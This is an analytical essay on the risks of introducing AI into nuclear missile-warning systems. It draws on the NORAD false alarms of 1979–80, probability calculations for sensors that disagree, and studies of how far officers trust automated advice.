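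Such measures have precedents. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever this might create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could add notice of planned outages and upgrades, so that a rival would know why a radar had stopped transmitting or why crews were moving missile equipment.

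The drawback of announcing an outage is that an enemy learns when the network is weakest. An attacker could also announce false maintenance to disguise its preparations. Governments would probably be most willing to announce work that rivals would see by satellite anyway, such as silo conversions. They would be more reluctant to announce software changes, which rivals cannot see and where notice would be most informative.

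Common test standards might do more for AI. The Arms Control Association suggests that talks could lead to measures for testing AI systems. The two sides could agree on situations that every warning program should handle, such as a demonstration explosion or a conventional missile strike, and each could run the tests at home without sharing its software. Neither could be sure that the other was reporting its results honestly, but engineers on both sides would at least have to think about the mistakes that worried their rivals. The list of situations would have to stay fairly general, because a detailed one might help an enemy design a deception that the tests don't cover.

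Governments could also exchange information about failures. In 1980 the United States published Hart and Goldwater's account of its false alerts, which Soviet officials could read. A state is unlikely to describe a fault in software it still uses, but it might describe one it has already fixed. Experts could start with unofficial talks. In 2024 the association also urged the United States and Russia to resume the official dialogue on strategic stability that Washington had suspended after the invasion of Ukraine, and to begin similar talks with China.

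Two states can use a crisis hotline without knowing what software the other uses. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first one in 1963. If a warning looked strange, a leader could ask the other side about it, though the other side might lie or might not reply before a missile landed. A hotline would be more useful in a slower crisis, for example to explain a failed upgrade or an accidental missile movement. It should use simple equipment separate from the main network, so that the same fault would be less likely to disable both.

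Governments can assess the risks of AI before they put it into service without a rival's consent. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard assessment for AI in American nuclear systems, covering false or invented outputs, how people use the tool, and security against attack. Testers would use data similar to what the tool would handle in service. They would watch operators work with it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and specialists would try to hack or mislead it. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would run the assessments. The memo also proposes adding the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to the council that oversees the American nuclear arsenal.

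This is the most practical of the remedies, but the memo does not set the error rate at which a tool would fail the assessment. It also gives Strategic Command a leading part in judging tools that the command wants to use. Strategic Command knows best how its officers work, but an assessment would be more credible if someone outside the command could block a tool. Publishing the method without the results might reassure rivals a little.

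### The modernisers' objection

Modernisers argue that a broad ban would block tools that make false alarms less likely. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to check whether the object was really a missile. Other programs could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such tools help to assess warnings, so a ban on AI in warning assessment would cover them.

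Some governments raised similar concerns about the UN resolution. Switzerland voted for it but said it could have given more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Swiss delegate also objected that one paragraph seemed to confuse the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks against opportunities.

The objection is strong against a blanket ban but much weaker against task-by-task approval. Even a tool meant to prevent false alarms can be dangerous, because software that removes false tracks may remove a real one, and a program that looks for broken sensors may reject a working sensor that has detected something new. Regulators could reduce this danger by letting such software label a track as doubtful but not delete it, so that an officer would still see it. This would save less work than automatic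 deletion, and the officer would have to decide how much attention to give a track labelled doubtful.

Supporters of a broader ban worry that each approval would make the next one easier, until leaders depended on AI advice that nobody had approved as a whole. Rules could require regulators to review the combined system as well as each new tool, and to give each approval an expiry date. The military would need to keep enough people trained to do the work without the software, because otherwise regulators would find it very hard to refuse a renewal.

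## Do changeovers cause false warnings?

The United States has already replaced the main computers of its missile-warning system while the system was in use. The upgrade at NORAD began in 1968 and was still unfinished in 1981, and during the work those computers repeatedly reported Soviet attacks that were not happening. Declassified memos and official inquiries show that the changeover caused some of the false alarms, mainly because engineers tested new equipment on a live network. They contain much less evidence that connections between old and new parts caused them.

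### A thirteen-year upgrade

NORAD's underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, began operating in 1966, and planning for better computers started immediately. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the resulting programme, 427M. One part handled messages, another processed missile warnings, and a third tracked satellites. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

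In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year making the standard software do this, and it had to postpone 49 warning requirements. Four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD, managed contracts with eight companies. The system was due to begin initial operation in 1976, but this was postponed to November 1981.

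In GAO's timetable, testing ended in November 1981, 26 months after software conversion was finished and the new equipment could start operating. Testing must therefore have begun in about September 1979, which fits Hart and Goldwater's statement that the system came on line that year. NORAD put the typical length of this stage at six months. All the computer-related false alarms described below happened in the first ten months of testing.

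### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and two other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. The attack was a simulation that had somehow entered the live warning system.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers at both noticed that these data did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the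 radars had detected no missiles from submarines.

Brown wrote that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes after the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way. By either count, the assessment took much of the time that a president would have had in a real attack.

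Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts differ on the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He had better access to the records than later writers, but he was defending the system.

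Early press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test the 427M computers, and it moved into the live display. Nobody could explain how. In March 1980, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure. The cause could have been a human error, a computer error or both.

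The link to the changeover is strong even without that detail. NORAD was running development tests on computers that also handled real warnings. Its officials had recognised the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but did not get the money. A finished system could have had a similar accident, because it would still have needed exercises with simulated attacks, but it would have needed far fewer development tests.

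### Two more mistakes with test data

Less famous incidents on 5 and 6 March 1980 provide even better evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both.

On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at PAVE PAWS West, a radar not yet in service. Two tests went well, but in the third the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. Staff recognised the error immediately.

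The next day's test involved the 427M system, a satellite, SAC and the Pentagon. Organisers had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, switched on lights to show that a test was under way and opened a voice line between the sites. During the test, staff in the United States told an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia to throw a switch. The operator put it in the wrong position, and the station sent test data as if they were real. Because of the precautions, everyone knew at once what had happened.

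No forces reacted on either day. Hartinger wrote to the chief of staff about a week later that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November failure. That exact failure did not recur, but test data had now been mistaken for real data three times in four months, each time by a different route.

### The faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, so that the bombers and refuelling tankers could escape if the attack was real. When the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.

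More false missiles then appeared on SAC's display. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also began to show an attack, and it soon showed that 220 ICBMs had landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) says that no SAC aircraft taxied or took off.

The fault was in a minicomputer at NORAD that turned warning data into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent these messages in the format of a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. In a four-digit number, one wrong digit could mean two missiles or 2,000, depending on its position.

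The chip changed digits at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients, so SAC and the Pentagon saw different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its officers could not see what their system was sending.

This randomness helped people to recognise the error. Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts reached the right conclusion within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, different posts had different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. The lack of damage where missiles had supposedly landed must also have been a strong clue.

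The response continued after staff knew the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered standard precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post in Hawaii prepared to launch. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and was about to tell the president that 2,200 missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. A 3 a.m. call fits June much better, because the November alarm came later in the morning.

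NORAD then ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to find the fault. It had also installed software to catch the error. On the afternoon of 6 June, the false numbers returned despite the software, and SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Some crews started their engines again. This time, NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon did not call a threat assessment conference.

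Investigators ruled out tarnish on the 46-cent chip's pins as the cause, and NORAD could not make the chip fail again in later tests. It had probably also caused a smaller incident on 28 May, when 2,020 false missiles appeared on SAC's display for six seconds. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real warning.

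### What the conference counts can show

If the changeover increased false warnings, the number of warning conferences might have risen with it. Hart and Goldwater give these figures:

| Missile display conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Routine, average per day | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Possible threat, average per week | 1.5 | 2.7 |

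Both rates rose sharply. If possible threats had arrived at a constant rate over the eighteen months, about 49 of the 147 would have come in the first half of 1980, but 69 did. If the events were independent, chance would produce a rise that large less than once in 1,000 times. They may not have been independent, because several missiles launched in one Soviet exercise could lead to several conferences.

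The figures do not show that the new computers caused the rise. Every routine conference began with a sensor, not a computer fault, so more Soviet launches or more work on the sensors could explain the increase. Officers may also have called conferences more readily after the scare in November. The figures start in 1979, so they include no period before the upgrade began.

A count of false data created by computers and communications equipment would be more useful, but NORAD kept no such records before June 1980. Its spokesmen estimated that the equipment created false data two or three times a year. Between 9 November and 6 June there were six known incidents involving the upgrade or its equipment, or four if the three caused by the chip are treated as one. Three a year would mean about two in seven months. The difference suggests a higher rate during testing, but the comparison relies on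 an estimate made without records and on a period chosen because it contained alarms.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences held in those eighteen months had nothing to do with the new computers, although their timing suggests a link to the upgrade. All four took place between October 1979 and June 1980, soon after the new equipment came on line.

On 3 October 1979, an older radar at Mount Hebo, on the West Coast, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, which prompted a conference call. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined at 4 a.m. and described the call that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", while Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track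 and the predicted time of impact was passing. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a falling space object with high confidence.

The other unrelated conference, on 15 March 1980, concerned real missiles. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that Soviet submarines had fired four in a training exercise, and that the range of possible paths for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

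### The fixes

After the November alarm, NORAD finally got its separate test centre. It cost $16 million, stood outside the mountain and worked like the 427M system. Engineers began using it in September 1980. They could now test software, including how it behaved under heavy load, without sending anything through the live warning network.

In response to the June alarms, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines and sent ordinary communications tests instead, so a stray digit in a test would no longer look like a missile. New software checked each message as it was prepared to make sure the outgoing numbers matched the incoming ones. NORAD also added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

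Engineers also added a check code, which the sender calculates from a message's contents and the receiver calculates again. If the two codes differ, the message changed on the way. This catches a fault on the line, but it can miss a fault that changes the message before the sender calculates the code. NORAD therefore also needed to check how the message was prepared.

SAC also changed its procedures. Previously, the duty officer had to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any sign of a missile attack. Under the new rules, the officer would usually first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, also records that the Joint Chiefs ordered NORAD to use its backup computer as the main source of outgoing warnings. This computer had different hardware and software, so the same fault was unlikely to affect it, but NORAD lost some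 of the displays it used for detailed assessments.

Comparing sources takes time, and aircraft near the coast might have only a few minutes to escape a missile from a submarine. Hart and Goldwater therefore considered SAC's early engine starts prudent. They also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if it had begun while they were trying to trace false data.

### Incompatibilities that outlasted the alarms

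The fixes dealt with the faults that had caused the alarms, but the four main command posts still processed data on two different systems. NORAD used the 427M system, while the others used one with different hardware and software. Bowsher (1985) told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the two systems could therefore produce different assessments from the same data. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but five years later it had still not resolved about half of the differences.

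Bowsher, the head of GAO, also reported that false events "have not stopped". Parts of the 427M system were becoming obsolete, and its functions were so closely connected that changing the software was very difficult. In 1982 the Pentagon promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by 1985 the earliest replacement date was 1992.

In June 1986, the command posts still did not process or display warnings identically, according to a summary of another GAO audit in The IT Law Wiki's *Attack Warning*. The planned modernisation was expected to correct most of the faults that auditors had found, but not these differences. This is the closest the NORAD record comes to supporting the argument that a mixed network is dangerous in itself. The auditors described how the command posts could disagree, but Bowsher did not link the differences to any particular false alarm.

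The next upgrade had similar troubles. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) found that, since agreeing a cost estimate for the programme, the Air Force had identified 11 new problems in making the upgrade's parts work together. No single office was responsible for solving them. The Air Force was also postponing some requirements to meet its short-term targets, which left more work for the later stages. It planned to have the upgrade fully working by 1996.

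For nearly all of the 28 years from 1968 to that planned date, NORAD was either building new computers or planning to replace them. Almost any false alarm in that period would have coincided with an upgrade, whatever its cause. To show that upgrades raise the rate of false alarms, researchers would need a long period without upgrades for comparison, and NORAD hardly had one.

### Greenland in 1960 and the Soviet Union in 1983

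Two other famous alarms came from new sensors. In October 1960 a warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Staff quickly realized the report was false. The station is usually said to have been operating for less than a month. It was less than two years old in any case, since the Pentagon approved the radar network in January 1958 and wanted Thule to start work in 1959.

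On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a small number of missiles. The satellites had misidentified reflected sunlight as the flames of missile motors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes the system as newly installed but gives no installation date. The system had probably been on regular duty for about a year.

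Both alarms happened because designers had not prepared a new sensor for a natural event. Such faults are likely to show up early, since a radar that watches the horizon will soon detect the rising moon. But neither alarm depended on a connection between old and new equipment. An entirely new warning network could have produced the same errors, and older equipment might have helped correct them.

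### Which alarms did the changeover cause?

| Date | Source of the alarm | Part played by the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Moon echoes on the Thule radar | New sensor; no known role for old equipment |
| 3 October 1979 | Rocket body on an older radar | None; coincidence |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack in the live system | Probable cause: development testing on live computers |
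| 5 March 1980 | Simulated target from a new radar | Direct cause: trial of the radar |
| 6 March 1980 | Test data sent as real | Direct cause: test of the 427M system, with an operator's mistake |
| 15 March 1980 | Real Soviet training launches | None; coincidence |
| 28 May and 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Partial at most: a random failure that poor message checks let through |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Partial: engineers were looking for the fault on the live system |
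| September 1983 | Sunlight on Soviet satellites | New sensor; no known role for old equipment |

The June alarms are the hardest to classify. A chip can fail in an old system or a new one. This small failure led to a reported attack because the system was designed to send blank attack warnings all day without checking them before they went out. A long period of use might have exposed this weakness earlier. But the public accounts do not show whether NORAD's older computers used the same kind of message, so it is unclear whether the upgrade introduced the weakness or the older system already had it.

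Even the chip may not have been new. According to GAO's timetable, the 427M equipment arrived around the end of 1973, almost six years before it could begin operating. If the minicomputer came with it, the chip was over six years old when it failed. A delay like this can leave a system with worn parts while it is still untested.

The two official inquiries disagreed about the wider cause of NORAD's problems. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow government rules for buying computers, which they thought guaranteed obsolete equipment, but they did not attribute the June alarms to those rules. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the upgrade's delays or the false alarms. It attributed the delays to divided management and unsuitable computers, and the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks. The delays may still have indirectly raised the risk of false alarms. If the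 amount of testing per month is the same, a 26-month testing stage creates more than four times as many opportunities for test data to enter the live system as a six-month stage.

Keeping old equipment can also cause false alarms. The radar at Mount Hebo had been in service for years when it caused one that led to a threat assessment conference. The Air Force later replaced it with PAVE PAWS West, which produced its false target during trials, before entering service, and caused a brief internal conference. These two incidents cannot show which radar was safer, but an alarm in a supervised trial is much easier to handle than one at 4 a.m. with no test under way.

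Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember alarms that reached the newspapers or caused aircraft to be moved, and troubled new systems attract auditors who record their faults. Some false warnings from the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. The best evidence against a link between changeovers and false warnings would be new systems that came into service without any false alarm, but nobody outside government can count them.

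The bias can also understate the danger of changeovers. The incidents of 5 and 6 March are among the clearest examples of alarms caused by a changeover, yet they are little known because nothing happened afterwards. If staff immediately caught similar errors in other trials, the public record probably omits most of them.

### What carries over to AI

None of these incidents involved machine learning, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often an AI-enabled system would raise a false alarm. How they happened is more useful.

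Simulated attacks will be even more common with machine-learning systems than they were at NORAD, because developers need them for training as well as testing. Developers may also retrain such systems often. If NORAD put a new version of a detection program into service every six months and tested each version alongside the live network for two months, the network would be in testing a third of the time, with no end date. Simulated missiles could reach a real display during any of these tests.

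Both rule-based and trained software can fail when natural events occur that their designers overlooked. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations. The moon over Greenland was such a situation. A program trained on thousands of examples might cope better with moonlight or reflected sunlight if the examples included them, but it could still fail on whatever its developers had left out.

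In 1980, staff could tell that the chip was producing nonsense because different screens showed different numbers. A machine-learning program that misread a heat signature could instead report the same believable attack to every command post. The simulated attack of November 1979 was also believable, since engineers had designed it to look real. Officers still rejected it within minutes because they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. If new software combined all the sensor data into one assessment and officers no longer received the data separately, they would lose this check, which worked in every NORAD computer alarm.

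AI could make it easier to reproduce a failure during an investigation. NORAD never reproduced the exact failure of November 1979 and could not make the chip fail again on demand. If engineers store the input and the exact version of a program, they can often reproduce a wrong answer by running it again. That would help them confirm a fault in the program, though not necessarily explain it. It would not help with a worn part or a switch in the wrong position.

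The main lesson from NORAD is to test away from the live network for as long as possible, but engineers eventually have to connect a new system to it. The error of 6 March happened during a test between real sites, with a ground station on the other side of the world, which a test centre in Colorado could not have fully reproduced. Three days' notice and an open phone line kept the error from becoming an alert.

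## Can people judge old and new warnings that disagree?

Conflicting displays revealed that the attack warnings of June 1980 were false, but if an AI-enabled sensor indicates an attack and an older sensor does not, both readings may look believable. Officers who knew how often each sensor was wrong could work out which to believe. In practice they will know this only roughly, and experiments suggest that people often trust software too much or too little.

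### What two alarms should mean

The figures in this example are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. An old sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. A new AI sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 such days. Their errors are independent.

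A billion such days would include 10,000 attacks. Both sensors would detect 9,405 of them (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.99). On the remaining days, both would give a false alarm about 100 times. So when both sensors report an attack, they are right in 9,405 of about 9,505 cases, or about 99 percent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors, *d*₁ and *d*₂ the two detection rates, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the two false-alarm rates. The chance of an attack given two alarms is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* = *p* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ and *b* = (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂. The same method covers the days when the sensors disagree:

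| Reading | Attack days per billion | Quiet days per billion | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarms | 9,405 | 100 | 99% |
| AI alarm only | 495 | about 1 million | 0.05% |
| Old alarm only | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| No alarm | 5 | about 999 million | 1 in 200 million |

Attacks are so rare that when only the AI sensor reports one, it is wrong about 2,000 times for every time it is right, despite its apparent accuracy. Its report still raises the estimated probability of an attack about 50-fold, which is a good reason to check other sources but a very poor reason to launch.

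The 0.05 percent figure also assumes that the old sensor could have detected this attack. If the AI sensor is warning of a type of missile that the old one cannot detect, the old sensor's silence is not evidence against an attack, and the chance of one is about 1 percent, or 20 times higher. Officers therefore need to know why a sensor has given no warning.

### When one sensor repeats the other's mistakes

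Suppose that both sensors use the same data feed, and that the AI system repeats half of the old sensor's false alarms. In a billion days the old sensor gives about 100,000 false alarms, so the AI system repeats 50,000 of them. Real attacks still trigger both sensors on 9,405 days. When both sensors give an alarm, there is a real attack in only 9,405 of about 59,400 cases, or 16 percent.

The screens would look the same as before, with two sensors in agreement. But after an alarm from the old sensor, an independent AI alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, while an alarm from an AI system that repeats half the old sensor's false alarms multiplies them by about two. Even a little repetition makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. If the AI system repeats one in 100 of the old sensor's false alarms, two alarms imply a 90 percent chance of an attack. If it repeats one in ten, the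 chance is about 48 percent.

Copying could happen in several ways in a half-replaced network. The AI program might receive its data through the old sensor's computer, or developers might have trained it on the old system's past classifications, including its mistakes. Some sharing is deliberate. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool might detect a real attack sooner, but officers could not treat its alarm as independent confirmation of warnings from the sensors that supply its data.

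### How likely an attack seemed beforehand

The starting estimate matters as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, an official might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000. Two alarms from sensors that share half their mistakes would then imply a 95 percent chance, up from 16 percent with the same sensors and a lower starting estimate. An AI alarm alone would imply about 5 percent. A false alarm is therefore most convincing in a severe crisis, when it is also most dangerous.

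Officials form the starting estimate from intelligence and political judgement rather than measuring it with an instrument. AI may have helped to prepare some of that intelligence. If the warning software already accounts for political tension, an official who raises the estimate because of the same tension counts it twice.

An AI system might also report a probability instead of an alarm. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) imagine an official who receives a model's estimate that a launch is 94 percent likely, but nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning. They contrast this official with Stanislav Petrov, whose console showed five missiles at its highest confidence level in 1983. In their account, Petrov overrode the warning because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail.

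Even a reliable model could mislead the official in this example. Suppose developers had trained it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. A score of 94 percent would then mean that readings like this one were about 16 times as common in attacks as in harmless events. On an ordinary day in the earlier example, such a reading would raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6,400. Engineers can adjust the score, but only by choosing a figure for how likely an attack is before any reading. Whoever sets that figure makes part of the president's judgement in advance, possibly by years.

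### Acting on either alarm or requiring both

Officers could respond when either sensor reports an attack, or only when both do. The table compares these rules, using the same invented figures:

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if the AI repeats half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensor alone | 5% | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 10,000 |
| AI sensor alone | 1% | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
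| Either sensor | 0.05% | 1 day in about 910 | 1 day in about 950 |
| Both sensors | 6% | 1 day in 10 million | 1 day in about 20,000 |

If a government acts on either alarm, it misses almost no attacks but gets a false alarm about every two and a half years. If it acts only when both systems raise an alarm, it misses about 120 times as many attacks. Joint false alarms then happen about once in 27,000 years if the two systems' errors are independent, but about once in 55 years if the AI repeats half of the old sensor's false alarms. A government that wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the rate of joint false alarms by a factor of about 500.

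Requiring both sensors to report an attack before raising an alarm misses slightly more attacks than using the old sensor alone, because the AI sensor can miss an attack that the old one detects. The requirement cuts false alarms a thousandfold if the sensors' errors are independent, but only halves them if the errors are shared, which may not justify the extra missed attacks.

Officers could use different rules for different responses. An alarm from either system could be enough for them to examine the raw data, call another command post or send bomber crews to their aircraft, because they can still stand down afterwards. They could require alarms from both systems before doing anything that is hard to reverse. Even the reversible steps carry some risk, because a rival may see the bombers preparing, but this arrangement makes some use of the more sensitive sensor without letting its alarm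 alone lead to war.

Nazir and Imtiaz discuss a related proposal called "default-to-delay", under which an unusual reading would automatically slow the process down instead of speeding it up. This suits a state with a second-strike capability. For a state that relies on launch on warning, a delay might use up all the time available. The right rule therefore depends on how well a state's forces would survive an attack, as well as on its sensors.

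### Error rates that nobody has measured

Engineers have no real attack to learn from, so they must estimate a real AI sensor's detection rate from simulations, tests and launches of other kinds. The detection rate matters less than one might expect for judging an alarm. If the AI sensor detected only 80 percent of attacks, two independent alarms would still imply an attack with a probability of about 99 percent, but the absence of an alarm from it would be much less reassuring.

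False-alarm rates matter more, and testers can measure them by running the sensor on quiet days, but this takes a long time. A sensor that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days has a 69 percent chance of having none in its first year. A sensor with three times that rate would still have a 33 percent chance. After one year without a false alarm, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about one in 120 days. If developers then retrained the program, its test record might no longer apply.

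It is even harder to measure how often both sensors give a false alarm together, though this determines whether two alarms mean a 99 percent or a 16 percent chance of a real attack. If the old sensor gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would have to wait more than 500 years to collect 20 of them and see how many the AI sensor repeated.

Engineers can learn faster how reliable the new program is by replaying old recordings through it, if anyone kept the raw data, and by feeding faults into a test copy. They can also study minor alarms, which are far more common than serious ones. These methods are worth using, but replayed data cover only past conditions, test faults cover only what somebody thought of, and a program that handles minor alarms well may still fail on a false alarm that looks like a real attack.

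An enemy can also change the error rate on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues describe how specially designed false data can make a deep-learning program misidentify something with high confidence. A false-alarm rate from peacetime testing is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody were trying to cause a false alarm or hide a real missile.

### Do officers trust software too much or too little?

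Automation bias is the danger that critics of AI in warning systems mention most. Researchers also study the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is good. *Black Box Warfare*, the largest study here with military participants, used a close replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants were less averse when the software had features that explained its recommendations.

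In earlier research, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that ordinary people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. These professionals worked in national security, according to a summary of a talk by Logg published by NSI, a research company. Their expertise led them to misjudge the software by trusting it too little.

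The fullest figures come from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the partly or fully hidden aircraft in each of ten pictures was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

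People who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge, and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they understand its limits.

A changeover might put many officers in that middle group, with some experience of the new tool but little of its failures. This is a guess, because the survey measured general knowledge of AI, not experience with a particular system. The measure of reliance is also crude because it counts dropping a wrong answer on good advice the same as dropping a right answer on bad advice. A high rate of switching therefore does not by itself prove bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice,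 barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help.

The survey also compared advisers described as having "undergone extensive testing" with advisers described as still in testing. For AI advice, the description of extensive testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. If officers behaved similarly, telling them that a warning program was still in testing might do little to make them more cautious.

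Accidents provide evidence of automation bias that surveys cannot. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn point out that established organisational practice was to default to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines US Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. It concludes that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes, and that training, design and better procedures can reduce it.

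The experiments and the accidents may conflict less than they seem to. In an experiment, people consider each recommendation separately and know that someone is studying their choice. Patriot crews worked in an organisation that had already made trusting the machine normal. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* adds that legal and career worries can push commanders towards the software's answer. An officer can defend a bad result more easily after following the program than after overruling it.

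Distrusting an AI program is a safer mistake in targeting than in early warning. An officer who distrusts a targeting program will often hold fire. But a warning program may correctly report no attack while the old sensor gives a false alarm, and an officer who distrusts the program in that case moves closer to war. Distrust is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Before drawing conclusions about nuclear warning, researchers would need to test both disagreements in which only the new program reports an attack and those in which only the old sensor does.

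Explanations could help officers decide which source to believe, but increasing their trust in the software helps only when the software is right. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that large language models can invent justifications and lead users to accept wrong recommendations. A list of the sensors and raw readings behind an alarm, which officers could check themselves, would be more useful to a warning crew than a fluent account of why the program was confident.

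### Training for two systems

Warning officers must understand both the old system and the new one to compare them, so they cannot specialise in one, as launch officers assigned to either Minuteman or Sentinel can. An officer with 60 hours a year for practice, for example, would have 30 hours for each system, and less if some of that time went to cases where the two disagree.

The content of the drills also matters. Training exercises tend to include many attacks because officers learn little from sessions in which nothing happens. In the invented example, if half of all practice sessions included an attack, an alarm from the AI sensor alone would be real 98 percent of the time in training but 0.05 percent of the time in service. An officer could do perfectly in training and still learn to trust alarms that are almost always false in service. Instructors could include many more false alarms,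 or at least tell officers how the drills differ from a normal shift.

Officers might also learn the opposite lesson on duty and stop taking lone AI alarms seriously, if every one they have seen was false. The state would then lose the chance to detect the 5 percent of attacks that the old sensor misses, which is why it bought the new one.

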